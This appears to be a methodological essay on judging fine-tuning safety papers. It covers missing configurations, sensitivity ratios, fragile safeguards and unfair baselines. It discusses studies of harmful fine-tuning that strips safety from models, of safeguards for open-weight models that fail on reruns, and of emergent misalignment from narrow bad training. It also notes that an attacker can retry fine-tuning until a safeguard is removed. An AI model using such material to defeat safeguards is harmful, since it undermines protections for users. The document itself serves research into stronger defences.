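The five reported gains in the table add up to 40 points, an average of 8. If the other seven configurations show no gain, the average over all 12 is 3.3 points. If the headline configuration is the best of the 12, none of the missing gains can exceed 12 points, so the average is at most 10.3. The 3.3-point figure assumes that the defence never makes the model refuse less often. If the missing gains averaged −2 points, the overall average would be 2.2.

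Working backwards from the claim can be more useful. For the grid to average 5 points, the seven missing results would have to average at least 2.9. A reviewer can then judge from the nearby results whether that is likely.

It is fair to assume no gain in the missing cells if the authors probably ran those configurations and left them out because of the results. A statement that they chose the best of 12 settings is good evidence that the runs exist. The assumption is also more reasonable if the effect could disappear within one grid step, as it might with the two earlier defences that worked only in a narrow band of learning rates in the *AsFT* experiments. Using the average makes sense only if the paper makes a claim about the whole grid, such as that the defence works at all common settings.

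Counting missing results as zero is unfair if the authors never ran those configurations or lost the results for unrelated reasons. *Survey of Active Learning Hyperparameters* (2025), a study of methods for choosing which data to label, covers a grid of 4,636,800 combinations, of which 75,924 are missing. Most of those exceeded a five-minute time limit, mainly on the largest datasets and with one method. Software errors scattered across the grid caused others, and the researchers filled the gaps by interpolation. Counting these results as zero would be wrong, though it would lower the overall average by only 1.6%. In the 12-cell example, doing so lowers the average by 58%.

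Interpolation is often a more realistic way to fill a gap. In the example, the gains after one epoch were 6 points at a learning rate of 0.00002 and 9 points at 0.0001, so the gain at 0.00005 was probably in between. *SPQR* supports this approach because it found that robustness declined smoothly as the learning rate rose. The five-epoch column has no results, so to fill it in, a reader would have to know how longer training affects safety, and published studies disagree about that.

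### Conflicting results on the number of epochs

Fraser and colleagues note that high computing costs usually lead researchers to run an experiment just once with fixed settings, which makes studies hard to compare. They point to two papers with opposite findings on how the number of epochs affects harmfulness. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, the rate of highly harmful answers from Llama-2 was 16.1% after one epoch, 16.7% after three and 13.0% after five. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, it fell from 31.8% to 27.3% and then 23.0%. Lyu and colleagues found that harmful answers generally became more common over six epochs when they used the same prompt format for training and testing.

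The two papers differ in more than the number of epochs. Llama-2 was fine-tuned on general instructions at a learning rate of 0.00002 in one and on mathematics problems at 0.0001 in the other, and the safety questions also differed. A grid combining both sets of results would lack the configurations needed to explain the disagreement, including longer training on general instructions at the higher learning rate and on mathematics at the lower one.

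Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B on two sets of 14,624 harmless instructions and answers, Dolly and Alpaca, with five seeds for each combination of model and dataset. They used LoRA with a learning rate of 0.00002 and a batch size of 64, and saved the model after each of five epochs, which produced 2 × 2 × 5 × 5 = 100 checkpoints. They made another 50 by training the Llama model on its own answers to the same questions.

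Fine-tuning on the original answers made both models substantially more harmful in every case. With further epochs, harmfulness either increased or stayed at the higher level. Training the Llama model on its own answers did much less damage, and on the Dolly questions it improved safety after one epoch. The researchers concluded that most of the harm came from the new content of the data rather than the mechanics of fine-tuning. These results are good evidence about training length at one learning rate, because each is based on five seeds. They can't show whether the pattern would be the same at a learning rate of 0.0001, and Fraser and colleagues list the learning rate among the settings that still need testing.

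A later study from the same group, *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues, 2026), found a different pattern. The group trained four models on five datasets, using two adapter ranks and two choices of which layers to adapt. They reported the mean and standard deviation over these four LoRA settings at each of five epochs, so no single setting had to represent the rest. On the tasks with checkable answers, safety generally got worse in the first two epochs and then recovered. Only the one-billion-parameter Llama model became more harmful on average. Some scores were unreliable because models trained on multiple-choice questions sometimes answered harmful requests with a single letter, and the automated judge rated many of these replies unsafe.

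Other recent results are just as mixed. *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning* (2026) found that training for three epochs instead of one often made little difference in English tests but reduced harmful answers in some tests in other languages, possibly because the models had become less capable. *Understanding and Preserving Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) found that harmful answers increased steadily as training continued on each of its datasets, though much less on mathematics and code than on openly harmful examples. A reader therefore can't assume that an unreported training length would have given a better or a worse result.

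### Which neighbours to run when a full grid costs too much

Authors may reply that they could not afford a full grid, and this is often true. Lyu and colleagues say they did not sweep more hyperparameters or repeat most experiments with other seeds because of the cost. One epoch on their general-instruction data took over 100 hours on A100 GPUs, and each safety test cost more than $5. Fraser and colleagues paid OpenAI $37.95 to fine-tune GPT-4o-mini once on Dolly and $17.42 on Alpaca. At those prices, 12 configurations with five seeds each would have cost about $2,300 on Dolly.

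Running a full grid takes much less compute on a small dataset. Li and colleagues needed 0.99 GPU-hours to fine-tune a model on their 2,400 examples. If all 108 configurations took about that long, the full grid used around 107 GPU-hours. A single run on WildJailbreak, one of the larger datasets in their comparison, took 289 GPU-hours.

A team that can't run the full grid can still run a few neighbours of the headline configuration. With five values for each of three hyperparameters, the grid has 125 configurations, but at most six differ from the headline by one step in one hyperparameter. The most useful are usually the next learning rates up and down. *Benign Samples Matter!* (2025), which studied harmless examples that damage safety, found that harmfulness rose to a plateau at learning rates above 0.00005. *DataRx* (2026) suggests that earlier studies may have underestimated the danger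 partly because they used low learning rates.

Researchers may even choose a low learning rate because of the results it gives. The survey *Harmful Fine-tuning Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* (2024) helpfully explains that it used a rate of 0.00001 partly because harmful answers did not increase much at that rate, and partly because the model still learned its task well. Researchers with enough compute for only one extra run should use the next higher rate if they propose a defence, and the next lower rate if they claim that fine-tuning causes harm.

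The learning rates tested also have to be close together. *Learning to Stay Safe* (2026) found that its defence kept harmful answers rare on a three-billion-parameter model at four learning rates from 0.0000002 to 0.0002. The range is wide, but if the rates were evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale, each was ten times the one before, and a narrow peak or dip between two of them could go unnoticed.

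A different training length is the next most useful neighbour because nobody can predict its effect reliably. Testing shorter lengths can take little extra work, since a team can save the model after each epoch and then only has to run the extra safety tests. This works best with a constant learning rate. If the rate falls to zero over a three-epoch run, the model saved after one epoch will differ from one trained for a single epoch with its own schedule. Batch size can usually be tested later, but it may need tests both above and below the reported value, since harmfulness in *Benign Samples Matter!* peaked at batch sizes between 10 and 20.

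The budget also has to cover repeated runs. Fraser and colleagues ask reviewers to consider whether five runs of one model might be worth more than single runs of five models. If the standard deviation between runs is 3 points, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of 4.2 points. One run of a neighbouring configuration can therefore reveal a drop from 12 points to zero, but not a drop from 12 to 9.

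Authors can avoid much of the suspicion by labelling each empty cell in the table as either never run or failed. *ExaTune* (2026), a tool for running complete grids, does part of this automatically by writing an error record whenever a run fails. In the 12-cell example, the authors could write: "We ran these five configurations and no others, because each run takes 40 GPU-hours. We fixed the list before the first run." Reviewers could check this against the sweep log. The authors would also have to limit their claim to the settings they tested, since the results for three of the headline configuration's four neighbours would still be unknown.

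## Effects that vanish under small changes to the training setup

A replicator who runs unreported configurations close to the headline one may find that the effect is much weaker or absent. Sometimes the effect disappears even when only the seed changes. Either result weakens the paper's claim, but it may not suggest cherry-picking, because an effect can be fragile even if the authors did not choose the configuration for its result.

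### Changes that should not matter

A small change here means one that should make no difference if the paper's claim is true. Suppose a paper claims that a defence keeps a chat model refusing harmful requests after customers fine-tune it on harmless data. Customers use different seeds, data orders and training programs, so the claim covers all of these. It also covers modest changes to the learning rate or its schedule and equivalent ways of formatting a prompt. If the paper instead claimed only that the defence works at a learning rate of 0.00005, a failure at 0.0001 would not contradict it, but a failure with a new seed would.

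What counts as a modest change depends on the setting. When Lee and colleagues swept the learning rate for plain LoRA, accuracy barely fell one step above the best rate but had collapsed three steps above it. A replicator who multiplied the best rate by five or six would therefore see the result vanish, but that would only show that very high learning rates ruin models. If a paper presents its learning rate as ordinary, changing it by a factor of about two is a fair test.

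### The sensitivity ratio

The sensitivity ratio measures how much of an effect remains one grid step away from the headline configuration:

S = (mean effect at the neighbouring configurations) / (effect at the headline configuration)

A ratio near 1 means the neighbours show about the same effect on average, and a ratio near 0 means they show almost none. Suppose a defence raises the refusal rate by an average of 12 points over five runs of the headline configuration, and by an average of 4 points over 20 runs spread evenly across its four neighbours. The ratio is 4/12, or 0.33, so moving one step from the headline configuration removes two thirds of the effect on average.

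The replicator then has to check whether seeds alone could explain the gap of 8 points. If single runs have a standard deviation of 3 points, the standard error of the gap is

3 × √(1/5 + 1/20) = 1.5 points

The gap is 5.3 standard errors, far more than luck would produce. The ratio has a standard error of about 0.07, so its true value probably lies between 0.20 and 0.47. With only one run of each configuration, the same gap would be 2.4 standard errors. If the headline effect is 2 or 3 points, noise in the denominator can make the ratio take almost any value, so it is better to report the gap alone.

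This calculation is valid only if the five headline runs are new. Suppose the defence adds 4 points at every configuration. If researchers publish the best of 12 single runs, selection adds 4.9 points on average, as in the cooking-question experiment, and they report a gain of about 8.9. A replicator who runs only the neighbouring configurations will find about 4 points, calculate a ratio of 0.45 and wrongly conclude that the effect depends on the settings. Fresh runs of the headline configuration would also give about 4 points, so the ratio would be about 1.

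The next table shows what the replicator could learn from five new runs if the paper reported 12 points and the neighbours average 4 points over 20 runs.

| Headline mean in fresh runs | Ratio | Gap in points | Gap in standard errors | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.33 | 8 | 5.3 | A real effect in a narrow range |
| 8 | 0.50 | 4 | 2.7 | Some luck and some sensitivity |
| 5 | 0.80 | 1 | 0.7 | Mostly luck, with no clear sensitivity |

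A paper should report a smaller effect if its main result was due to luck. If the effect is real but appears only in a narrow range of training setups, the paper can keep the number but has to limit the claim to those setups.

Averaging the neighbours can also hide a steep slope. *SPQR*, a benchmark of safety methods for image generators, scores robustness to harmless further training from 0 to 1, using LoRA adapters of rank 4, 8 and 16. A method called SPM, applied to Stable Diffusion 1.5, scores 0.742, 0.571 and 0.398 at these ranks. If the headline configuration is rank 8, the benchmark's default, its two neighbours average 0.570. The ratio of the headline score to that average is almost exactly 1, yet the score falls by nearly half from rank 4 to rank 16. A reviewer should therefore look at each neighbour separately, especially those that make the claim harder to satisfy, which for a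 defence are usually the ones with stronger training.

Replicators can cherry-pick too. Suppose an effect is 12 points at every configuration, and a replicator tries 20 small changes with one run each. If results vary between runs with a standard deviation of 3 points, the lowest of the 20 will be about 6.4 points on average. A replicator who reported only that result would seem to show that a small change cuts the effect almost in half. Reporting all 20 results avoids this.

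### Two safeguards under repeated tests

Qi and colleagues studied how such small changes affect the evaluation of safeguards. They examined two published safeguards for open-weight models, which anyone can download and train further. Both were meant to survive such training. The researchers chose them because the original papers clearly defined what the safeguards should withstand and what would count as failure. They repeated tests from those papers on the released models, using five seeds for each test, and checked with the original researchers that they had reproduced the methods correctly.

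The published scores were within the range of the reruns, so they were plausible results. But the range was wide, and in most tests the worst of the five runs scored close to the unprotected model. The published scores alone made the safeguards look much more reliable than they were.

A single test can easily mislead. If a safeguard fails in 30% of training runs, a test of one run will pass 70% of the time, and researchers will report the pass in good faith. Tests of five runs will include at least one failure 83% of the time. Even five passes are compatible, at the usual 95% confidence level, with a failure rate as high as 45%.

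The original researchers may never have seen this variation. For one safeguard, their evaluation code always presented the training data in the same order and generated the model's most likely answer, so every run of the same test gave the same score. Qi and colleagues reproduced the published results when they also kept the order fixed, and saw the variation only when they shuffled the data.

They also replaced each team's custom training code with a widely used program while keeping the hyperparameters the same, and the results changed noticeably. Part of the difference may come from a correction, because the original code for one safeguard calculated the training loss incorrectly and the new code fixed this. The researchers also found that about three quarters of the test questions for this safeguard appeared in its training data. They kept the overlapping data in their main comparison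 to stay close to the original setup, and ran a separate test without the overlap.

The results also changed with the prompt format and with a slight modification of the training configuration that the original tests had not covered. An early version of one safeguard seemed to have removed dangerous knowledge from a model, because the model scored no better than chance on a multiple-choice test. With an equivalent prompt format and a different way of reading its answers, the model scored well above chance. A later version of the safeguard no longer had this weakness, but it was overcautious about harmless questions in the same field.

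Averaging can also obscure failures. The paper on one of the safeguards reported the mean result of 28 tests in its main table, and two of those tests had largely defeated the safeguard. The original researchers disclosed both failures, but they had little effect on the mean. As a simplified example, if a safeguard lost nothing in 26 tests and everything in two, the average loss would be only about 7%.

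The average also depends on which tests the researchers included. Of the 28 tests, 20 used the same dataset and the same basic training procedure with different hyperparameters. If 26 tests were near copies of one another and the two failures came from a different kind of test, giving each kind equal weight would raise the average loss from 7% to 50%. Qi and colleagues recommend accounting for such clusters when averaging, and emphasising the worst result when the purpose is security.

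The study compares a well-defined claim about a safeguard to the rating of a burglar-resistant safe. A TL-15 rating certifies that a safe can withstand an expert with a limited set of common tools for 15 minutes. It doesn't cover longer attacks or other tools. A paper on a safeguard could likewise list the kinds of training it covers, repeat each test with several seeds and report the worst run. The study covers only two safeguards, so it can't show how common these problems are, but it does show that an accurately reported score can give a false impression of reliability.

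### Realignment that depended on the length of the answers

A result can also depend on an accidental feature of the training data. *An Emergent Mirage* (Rao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) examines emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on narrow bad examples also behaves harmfully on unrelated questions. Earlier studies had found that a little training on good examples reverses this harmful behaviour, a process called realignment.

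The researchers trained a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. They also tried starting and ending with safe advice, with risky advice in between. The two datasets contained risky and safe answers to the same 6,000 questions. At regular intervals, the researchers asked the model eight harmless questions 50 times each, and GPT-4o-mini rated the 400 answers from 0 to 100 for alignment with human values and for coherence. They counted an answer as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and, to exclude gibberish, above 50 for coherence.

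Training on risky advice caused emergent misalignment, as in the earlier studies. About 40 safe examples then reduced it sharply, and the model stayed aligned even when training on risky advice resumed. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When Rao and colleagues made the two sets of answers similar in length, the apparent rapid realignment largely disappeared, and further risky advice could make the model misaligned again.

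Matching the lengths counts as a small change here, although it alters the data instead of a hyperparameter. If the good content of the advice had realigned the model, the length of the answers should not have mattered. The change undermined the claim about realignment, but emergent misalignment still occurred. Rao and colleagues state that existing demonstrations may overestimate how robust emergent misalignment is, but that their results do not mean it is absent.

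The evidence for that broader warning is limited. The researchers generated the long safe answers themselves with GPT-4o, so the flaw they found was in their own dataset, and earlier studies of realignment may not share it. They used one base model and mainly one dataset, though they saw similar trends with bad medical advice. They also don't mention repeating the training with different seeds, so readers can't compare the effect of answer length with the variation between runs. That variation could be much larger than the sampling error, which is about 2 points for a sample of 400 answers if 20% are misaligned.

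Rao and colleagues also tested whether a change inside the model marks the start of misalignment. An earlier study had found that the LoRA weights abruptly changed direction during training as the model became misaligned. To look for such a turn, the researchers took the weights v at step t and calculated

cos(vₜ₋₅ − vₜ, vₜ₊₅ − vₜ)

The result is −1 if the weights move in a straight line, because the two differences then point in opposite directions, and +1 if the weights retrace their path. The researchers found a sudden spike near step 200 of the first phase, but it did not match the rise in misalignment, and no such spike appeared in the next two phases. At least in this experiment, the signal could not have warned of misalignment.

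### When authors publish their own sensitivity tests

Some papers report results for a range of settings, so readers can compare the chosen configuration with its neighbours. *AsFT* does this for a defence that penalises changes to the model's weights in directions that seem to damage safety. The strength of the penalty, λ, is 1 in the main experiments. Harmful answers became less common as λ increased, while accuracy on the fine-tuning task stayed about the same until λ exceeded 10. *AsFT* recommends values from 0.1 to 10, so 1 is well inside the range that works.

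Reporting accuracy as well as harmfulness is essential here, because a strong enough penalty would keep a model safe by preventing it from learning anything. The researchers also penalised movement in a different direction, the one in which the original safety training had moved the weights, and harmful answers remained common at every value of λ. The benefit therefore depends on the direction of the penalty, not just on restricting the weights.

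*AsFT* was effective over a wider range of learning rates than the two competing defences, but the paper does not discuss whether the models still learned their task at the lowest rates. Training that barely changes a safe model will leave it safe, so any defence will appear to work if the learning rate is low enough.

The defence in *Learning to Stay Safe* kept harmful answers rare at all four learning rates from 0.0000002 to 0.0002. The paper describes this range as two orders of magnitude, but it is three, since the highest rate is 1,000 times the lowest. The competing defence in the same test got much worse only at the higher rates, which suggests that the lower rates may have had little effect on either model.

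A rough calculation supports this suspicion. The optimizer, a version of Adam, changes each trained weight by at most about the learning rate per step. The main experiments used 300 examples, a batch size of 8 and 20 epochs, or about 760 steps. If the learning-rate test ran for as many steps, no trained weight could have moved by more than about 0.00015 at the lowest rate, compared with 0.15 at the highest.

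The best way to settle the question is to train an undefended model at each learning rate. If it still refuses harmful requests after training at 0.0000002, the defence had nothing to prevent at that rate, so its success there is not evidence that it works. If the undefended model becomes harmful at only two of the four rates, the test provides evidence about only those two. The result at 0.0002 is probably the most useful, because that rate is twice the one in the main experiments and so tests the defence under somewhat stronger training. The paper also includes learning-rate tests for five models, with both LoRA and full fine-tuning, but these again show only how often the models gave harmful answers.

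*SPQR* has a similar gap because it reports only robustness at each learning rate. The researchers measured robustness after training had converged, which is some reassurance that the models had learned. Image quality and how well images matched their prompts would have been better evidence, and the researchers measured both in their main experiments.

The paper also says its main experiments used a learning rate in the middle of the tested range, but its table of settings lists 0.0001, the highest rate tested, and a single seed. This matters little for the ranking of the methods, which was the same at every rate. It matters more for the claim that harmless training often damages safety, because the highest rate caused the most damage. The results at lower rates are a better guide to the typical size of the damage, provided that the models learned something at those rates.

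A sensitivity test can also cover choices made after training. *SPQR* combines safety, prompt matching, image quality and robustness into one score, and recalculates the ranking with nine variants of the formula. The rank correlation with the original order, where 1 means an identical order, was never below 0.964, and the top three methods were always the same. The ranking therefore depends very little on the formula. But all nine variants use the same trained models, so they don't show how the ranking would change with new seeds.

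### What a vanished effect refutes

Suppose fresh runs confirm the worked example, with a gain of 12 points at the headline configuration and an average gain of 4 points at its neighbours. This result damages a claim of general robustness more than any other kind of claim. A claim that the defence works at all ordinary settings is false if one of the neighbours is an ordinary setting and the defence repeatedly fails there.

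A failure counts against a claim only if it occurs under conditions the claim covers and doesn't come from a bug in the replicator's code. Qi and colleagues tested each safeguard only against the kinds of attack it was designed to resist, so the failures they found count against the original claims. If a paper openly excludes high learning rates, a failure at a high rate only confirms that stated limit.

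If a claim is about ordinary customers, authors can fairly reply that failures are rare and most users will never encounter one. When a safeguard fails in 30% of runs, a customer who trains a model once has a 30% chance of losing it. Someone who wants to remove the safeguard can keep trying until a run succeeds, so it offers almost no protection against that person. Reviewers therefore have to judge a paper that claims security against deliberate attacks by its worst run, while a paper about accidental damage can reasonably report an average and the spread.

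A claim that an effect can occur is much harder to refute by changing the settings. The 12-point gain in five fresh runs has a standard error of 1.3 points, which puts it about nine standard errors from zero, so the effect is real at that configuration even if it is absent everywhere else. How much it matters in practice depends on who uses the configuration. If fine-tuning on harmless data damages safety only at one learning rate, but that rate is a large provider's default, many customers could be affected. If nobody would normally choose that rate, the result may still help researchers understand how the damage happens.

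A real effect can be hard to confirm if it appears only in a narrow range of configurations. A replicator who uses slightly different code may miss the effect and conclude that it never existed. A null result at a neighbouring configuration does not count as a failed replication of the headline result, which is another reason to rerun the headline configuration itself.

None of this proves cherry-picking. Tuning is meant to find settings that work better than those around them, so a sensitivity ratio below 1 is normal for any tuned configuration, including one from a fully reported search. Suppose, with invented figures, that 70% of cherry-picked papers and 40% of honest ones have a ratio below 0.5. Such a ratio would then multiply the odds of cherry-picking by 1.75, raising a prior probability of 20% to only 30%. The fixed data order in one safeguard's tests and the long answers in the realignment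 experiment also show that researchers can get a fragile result without choosing it from several.

Fragile results can accumulate in a literature even when no team has cherry-picked its configuration. Suppose an effect appears in only one of 12 configurations, and 60 teams each try one configuration at random. About five teams will find the effect and publish it, while the others will probably move on to something else. All five papers will have low sensitivity ratios, even though each team's sweep log will contain only one run.

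## Unexplained departures from standard recipes, in the method and in its baselines

If an effect appears only in a narrow range of settings, a reader will want to know why the authors chose those settings. Authors who used standard settings probably did not choose them to get the result. There may be a good reason for unusual settings, and a reviewer can ask for it. Baselines often have the opposite problem, because authors who tune the settings for their own method may leave the baseline at standard values that suit it badly.

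### Establishing the standard recipe

A recipe is standard only for a particular kind of training. A learning rate that is normal for updating all of a model's weights is usually too low for LoRA, so Thinking Machines multiplies its base rate by 10 when using LoRA. A reviewer therefore first notes which model the authors trained, whether they used LoRA, and how much data they had.

Library and provider defaults are the settings a user gets by changing nothing. Defaults change, so the reviewer should look them up for the software version the authors used. The earlier paper that the authors build on shows their starting recipe, and its released code is usually a better guide than its text. Tuning studies, which sweep settings to find what works, show how far the usual values are from the best ones.

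Sources for the standard recipe, such as default settings and earlier papers, often disagree, so the standard recipe is a range of settings. Which source matters most depends on what the paper claims. Defaults matter most for a claim about ordinary customers. If a paper claims to beat an earlier defence, the settings in that defence's own paper matter more.

In LoRA, the adapter's strength depends on the multiplier α/r, where α is a scaling factor and r is the rank. *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments that favour setting α to 2r, which makes the multiplier 2. Lee and colleagues set α equal to r, for a multiplier of 1. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026), a study of emergent misalignment, also set α to 2r, with a rank of 32 and an α of 64. But it used rank-stabilised LoRA, which divides α by √r instead of r, so its multiplier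 was 64/√32, or about 11.3. Two papers can therefore report the same rank and α and still differ almost sixfold in adapter strength, so reviewers should compare the multipliers.

For safety fine-tuning, there may be no standard recipe. Fraser and colleagues note that researchers have generally not explored how the learning rate and the optimizer affect safety. Vishnubhotla and colleagues compare the papers on two highly cited defences, SaLoRA and SafeLoRA, which both modify LoRA to preserve safety. The experiments in the two papers differ in the layers fine-tuned, the ranks, the learning rates, the numbers of epochs, the harmful questions and the judges. A paper on a third defence can't match both setups, so a departure from one of them means little.

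Once the reviewer has a range for each setting, they can list the departures in a short table. This one is for an invented paper on a defence that keeps a model safe while customers fine-tune it with LoRA.

| Setting | Usual range | Paper | Stated reason | Effect on the claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning rate | 0.0001–0.0003 | 0.00001 | None | Favours it |
| Batch size | 16–64 | 64 | None needed | – |
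| Adapter rank | 8–32 | 64 | Copied from the earlier defence | Unclear |
| Epochs | 1–3 | 5 | Accuracy was still rising | Probably works against it |

The reviewer should ask why the learning rate is ten times below the usual range, since this makes the model easier to defend. Much smaller changes can matter. When *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* raised the learning rate from 0.00002 to 0.00005 at a batch size of 64, the share of highly harmful answers rose from 15.8% to 31.5%.

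A single unexplained departure is weak evidence of cherry-picking. Suppose an honest paper reports eight settings, each with a 5% chance of an unexplained departure that happens to favour the claim. If these chances are independent, 1 − 0.95⁸, or 34%, of honest papers will contain at least one. Even if every cherry-picked paper contained one, finding one would raise the probability of cherry-picking from 20% to only 43%.

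One departure from a standard recipe may also justify another. In the sweeps by Lee and colleagues, the best learning rate for plain LoRA rose from 0.0002 at a batch size of 16 to 0.0011 at a batch size of 128. When a paper reports both an unusually large batch and an unusually high learning rate, the high rate may be a sensible adjustment to the batch size.

### Two explained departures and one loose end

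*BLOCK-EM* explains a change of schedule well. In an appendix, it reports using a falling learning rate for its usual single epoch and a constant one for longer runs, and gives the reason for the change.

A reader can check with simple arithmetic that the constant rate works as the researchers intended, giving the first epoch about the same effect on the model as the falling schedule does. With 5,900 examples and a batch size of 64, one epoch takes about 92 steps. Under either schedule, the learning rates of those steps average 0.0000375 and add up to about 0.0035. If the researchers had instead stretched the falling schedule over two epochs, the first epoch's learning rate would have averaged 0.000056, and its total would have been 50% higher.

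The departure also doesn't make the method look better. The method penalises changes in selected internal features of the model to prevent emergent misalignment. In the one-epoch runs, a strong penalty reduced misaligned answers from 40% to 2.8%, though 12% of answers became incoherent. In the longer runs, misalignment gradually returned. With a more moderate penalty, it reached about 32% after two epochs. According to the appendix, no conclusion depends on comparing the first epoch of the long runs with the short runs.

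*BLOCK-EM* also discloses, in an appendix, that its main results came from a variant of the rule its main text gives for selecting internal features. The researchers described the simpler rule for readability and saw no meaningful difference between the two. They also report results for 15 sets of features, obtained with several versions of the procedure. The variant would have looked much worse if a reviewer had found it only in the released code.

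*Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (Turner and colleagues, 2025) departs much further from the usual recipe. A model organism is a model that researchers train to show a bad behaviour so that they can study it. Rao and colleagues, who reused the setup, report that it has a single rank-1 adapter with an α of 256. The 2r rule would set α to 2, so the multiplier is 128 times as large as usual.

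Turner and colleagues used a rank-1 adapter because they were looking for a minimal version of emergent misalignment. Such an adapter can change a layer's output in only one direction, which is easy to follow during training. The low rank also makes misalignment harder to produce, and so makes it harder to show that narrow training can cause it.

The large α has the opposite effect. Adam-type optimizers change each trained parameter by roughly the learning rate at each step, regardless of gradient size, so multiplying the adapter's output by a larger factor acts much like raising the learning rate. One direction probably needs a stronger push than 32 do, which is a plausible reason for a large α but not for 256 in particular. A reviewer could reasonably ask for the results at 64 and 128.

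Rao and colleagues also trained a more ordinary adapter, with a rank of 32, an α of 64 and half the learning rate, and emergent misalignment appeared in both setups. The unusual rank-1 adapter therefore does little to weaken the claim that the effect occurs. It matters more for claims about what happens inside the model, because only that adapter has a single direction to track.

A departure can also be a mismatch within a paper. Kim and colleagues propose a defence that keeps a running average of the model's weights during fine-tuning:

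θ_avg ← η θ_avg + (1 − η) θ

Here θ stands for the current weights, and η sets how much of the old average to keep. The description of the experiments gives η as 0.1, but the table that compares values of η has no row for 0.1. It shows the headline result, 2.70% unsafe answers with a usefulness score of 4.33, at 0.25. It also lists 10.19% unsafe answers at 0.01 and 0% at 0.4, where usefulness fell to 3.29.

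The researchers most likely changed the setting and forgot to update the text. They published the less favourable values, so there is little reason to suspect cherry-picking. But someone who follows the text and uses 0.1 could get a noticeably worse result and wrongly conclude that the method doesn't work.

### Why a shared learning rate can favour one method

Training the new method and the baseline with identical settings may not give a fair comparison, because the best learning rate depends on the curvature of the loss, which can differ between methods. Many papers nonetheless present such comparisons as fair.

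Curvature measures how quickly the slope of the loss changes as the weights move. In the simplest case, the model has one weight θ and the loss is ½λθ², where λ is the curvature and the best value of θ is zero. The slope is λθ, so a training step with learning rate η changes the weight from θ to

θ − ηλθ = (1 − ηλ)θ

If the learning rate η is 1/λ, where λ is the curvature, a single step reaches the best value. If η is much smaller, the weight moves slowly towards zero. If η is greater than 2/λ, each step overshoots so far that the weight ends up further away, and training diverges. The best learning rate is therefore inversely proportional to the curvature.

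Suppose the curvature is 1,000 for method A and 10,000 for method B. At a shared learning rate of 0.0001, B reaches the best value in one step, while A has covered only 65% of the distance after ten steps. At a shared rate of 0.001, A reaches the best value in one step, while B diverges, with its error growing ninefold at each step. Both methods can reach the same loss, but the choice of shared rate can make either one look useless.

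A real model has millions of trainable weights, and its curvature differs by direction. The direction with the highest curvature limits the learning rate. That curvature is the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, the matrix of the loss's second derivatives. Lee and colleagues estimated this eigenvalue at the start of training for plain LoRA and five variants that differ from it only in the starting values of the trained matrices, A and B. It was about ten times as high for PiSSA as for plain LoRA, which matches PiSSA's need for a learning rate about ten times lower. A likely reason is that plain LoRA starts with B at zero, while PiSSA fills both matrices with the largest components of the original weights. The layer uses the product BA, so a small change to A has a greater effect when B is large.

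The relationship was only approximate for the other variants. OLoRA and LoRA-GA had up to 100 times the curvature of plain LoRA, but their best learning rates were only about 18 times lower. Curvature at the start of training also doesn't predict which method will break down first. On Llama-2-7B, PiSSA reached 27.83% on mathematics at a learning rate of 0.0011, while each of the other methods had collapsed on mathematics, coding or both. Researchers can use the calculation to decide which way to shift the range of learning rates for a new method, but they still have to run the sweep.

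The results for Gemma-3-1B on mathematics, at a batch size of 64, show how much the choice of a shared rate can matter.

| Learning rate | Plain LoRA | PiSSA | Apparent lead of PiSSA (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00002 | 9.1% | 13.7% | 4.6 |
| 0.0002 | 17.5% | 20.7% | 3.1 |
| 0.00063 | 20.5% | 19.1% | −1.4 |
| 0.0011 | 19.8% | 15.5% | −4.3 |
| Each method's best | 20.5% | 20.7% | 0.2 |

A paper that used only the lowest of these learning rates would report that PiSSA improves accuracy by half. Batch size can also reverse the result. At a learning rate of 0.0002, PiSSA was 0.9 points worse than plain LoRA with a batch size of 16 but 3.7 points better with 128.

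Safety comparisons can have the same problem. In *AsFT*'s experiments, two older defences worked only in a narrow range of learning rates. A comparison at one shared rate could therefore show the new defence barely ahead if that rate fell inside the range, or far ahead if it fell outside.

### What happened when researchers tuned the baseline

Lee and colleagues surveyed 64 LoRA papers, 54 from major conferences and journals over the past three years and ten prominent or recent preprints, and found that 46 presented results under a fixed learning rate. They also recorded whether each paper tuned the batch size and whether it compared its method with plain LoRA at several ranks. Only one paper varied the learning rate, the batch size and the rank. Many of the papers that did tune reported only the best result, so readers can't tell whether the search included the best setting for each method.

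Some papers in this literature report very large gains. The DoRA paper reported a 37.2% improvement over plain LoRA on common-sense reasoning, and the LoFT paper reported a further 40.0% over DoRA on the same tests. Both methods are among the nine variants that Lee and colleagues retested.

Lee and colleagues tested up to 16 learning rates for each method and averaged the results over three runs. When they trained a small model, Qwen3-0.6B, on mathematics, the best and worst of the ten methods differed by only 0.84 points, and the top two by 0.02. In most of the tests on larger models, they compared only plain LoRA and four variants. The gap between best and worst was 0.52 points for Gemma-3-1B on mathematics, 0.43 for Llama-2-7B on mathematics and 1.75 on code, and 1.81 for Llama-2-13B on mathematics.

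Tuning only the batch size would not have been enough. With the learning rate held at 0.00002, PiSSA's accuracy on Gemma did not exceed 16.1% at any of the three batch sizes. Tuning the learning rate at a fixed batch size brought accuracy to about 20.6% for each batch size.

In a separate study, He and colleagues reached much the same conclusion. They ran more than 3,000 experiments with 20 LoRA variants on 22 tasks, including text generation and image classification. The learning rate affected the results more than any other hyperparameter, and plain LoRA with suitable settings matched or beat most of the variants. Lee and colleagues point out that this study used one size of language model and a fixed rank and training length. Their own work varied all three but covered fewer variants.

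Some reported improvements may still be real. LoRA-One, a variant that Lee and colleagues did not test, beat plain LoRA by about 2% on Llama in a paper that swept the learning rate thoroughly. Small differences can depend on the rank. On mathematics, PiSSA was up to 1.67 points worse than plain LoRA at ranks 32 and below, but 0.33 points better at rank 256. Lee and colleagues measured only accuracy on the new task. A variant that is no more accurate might still preserve more of what the model learned earlier, which could matter more for safety.

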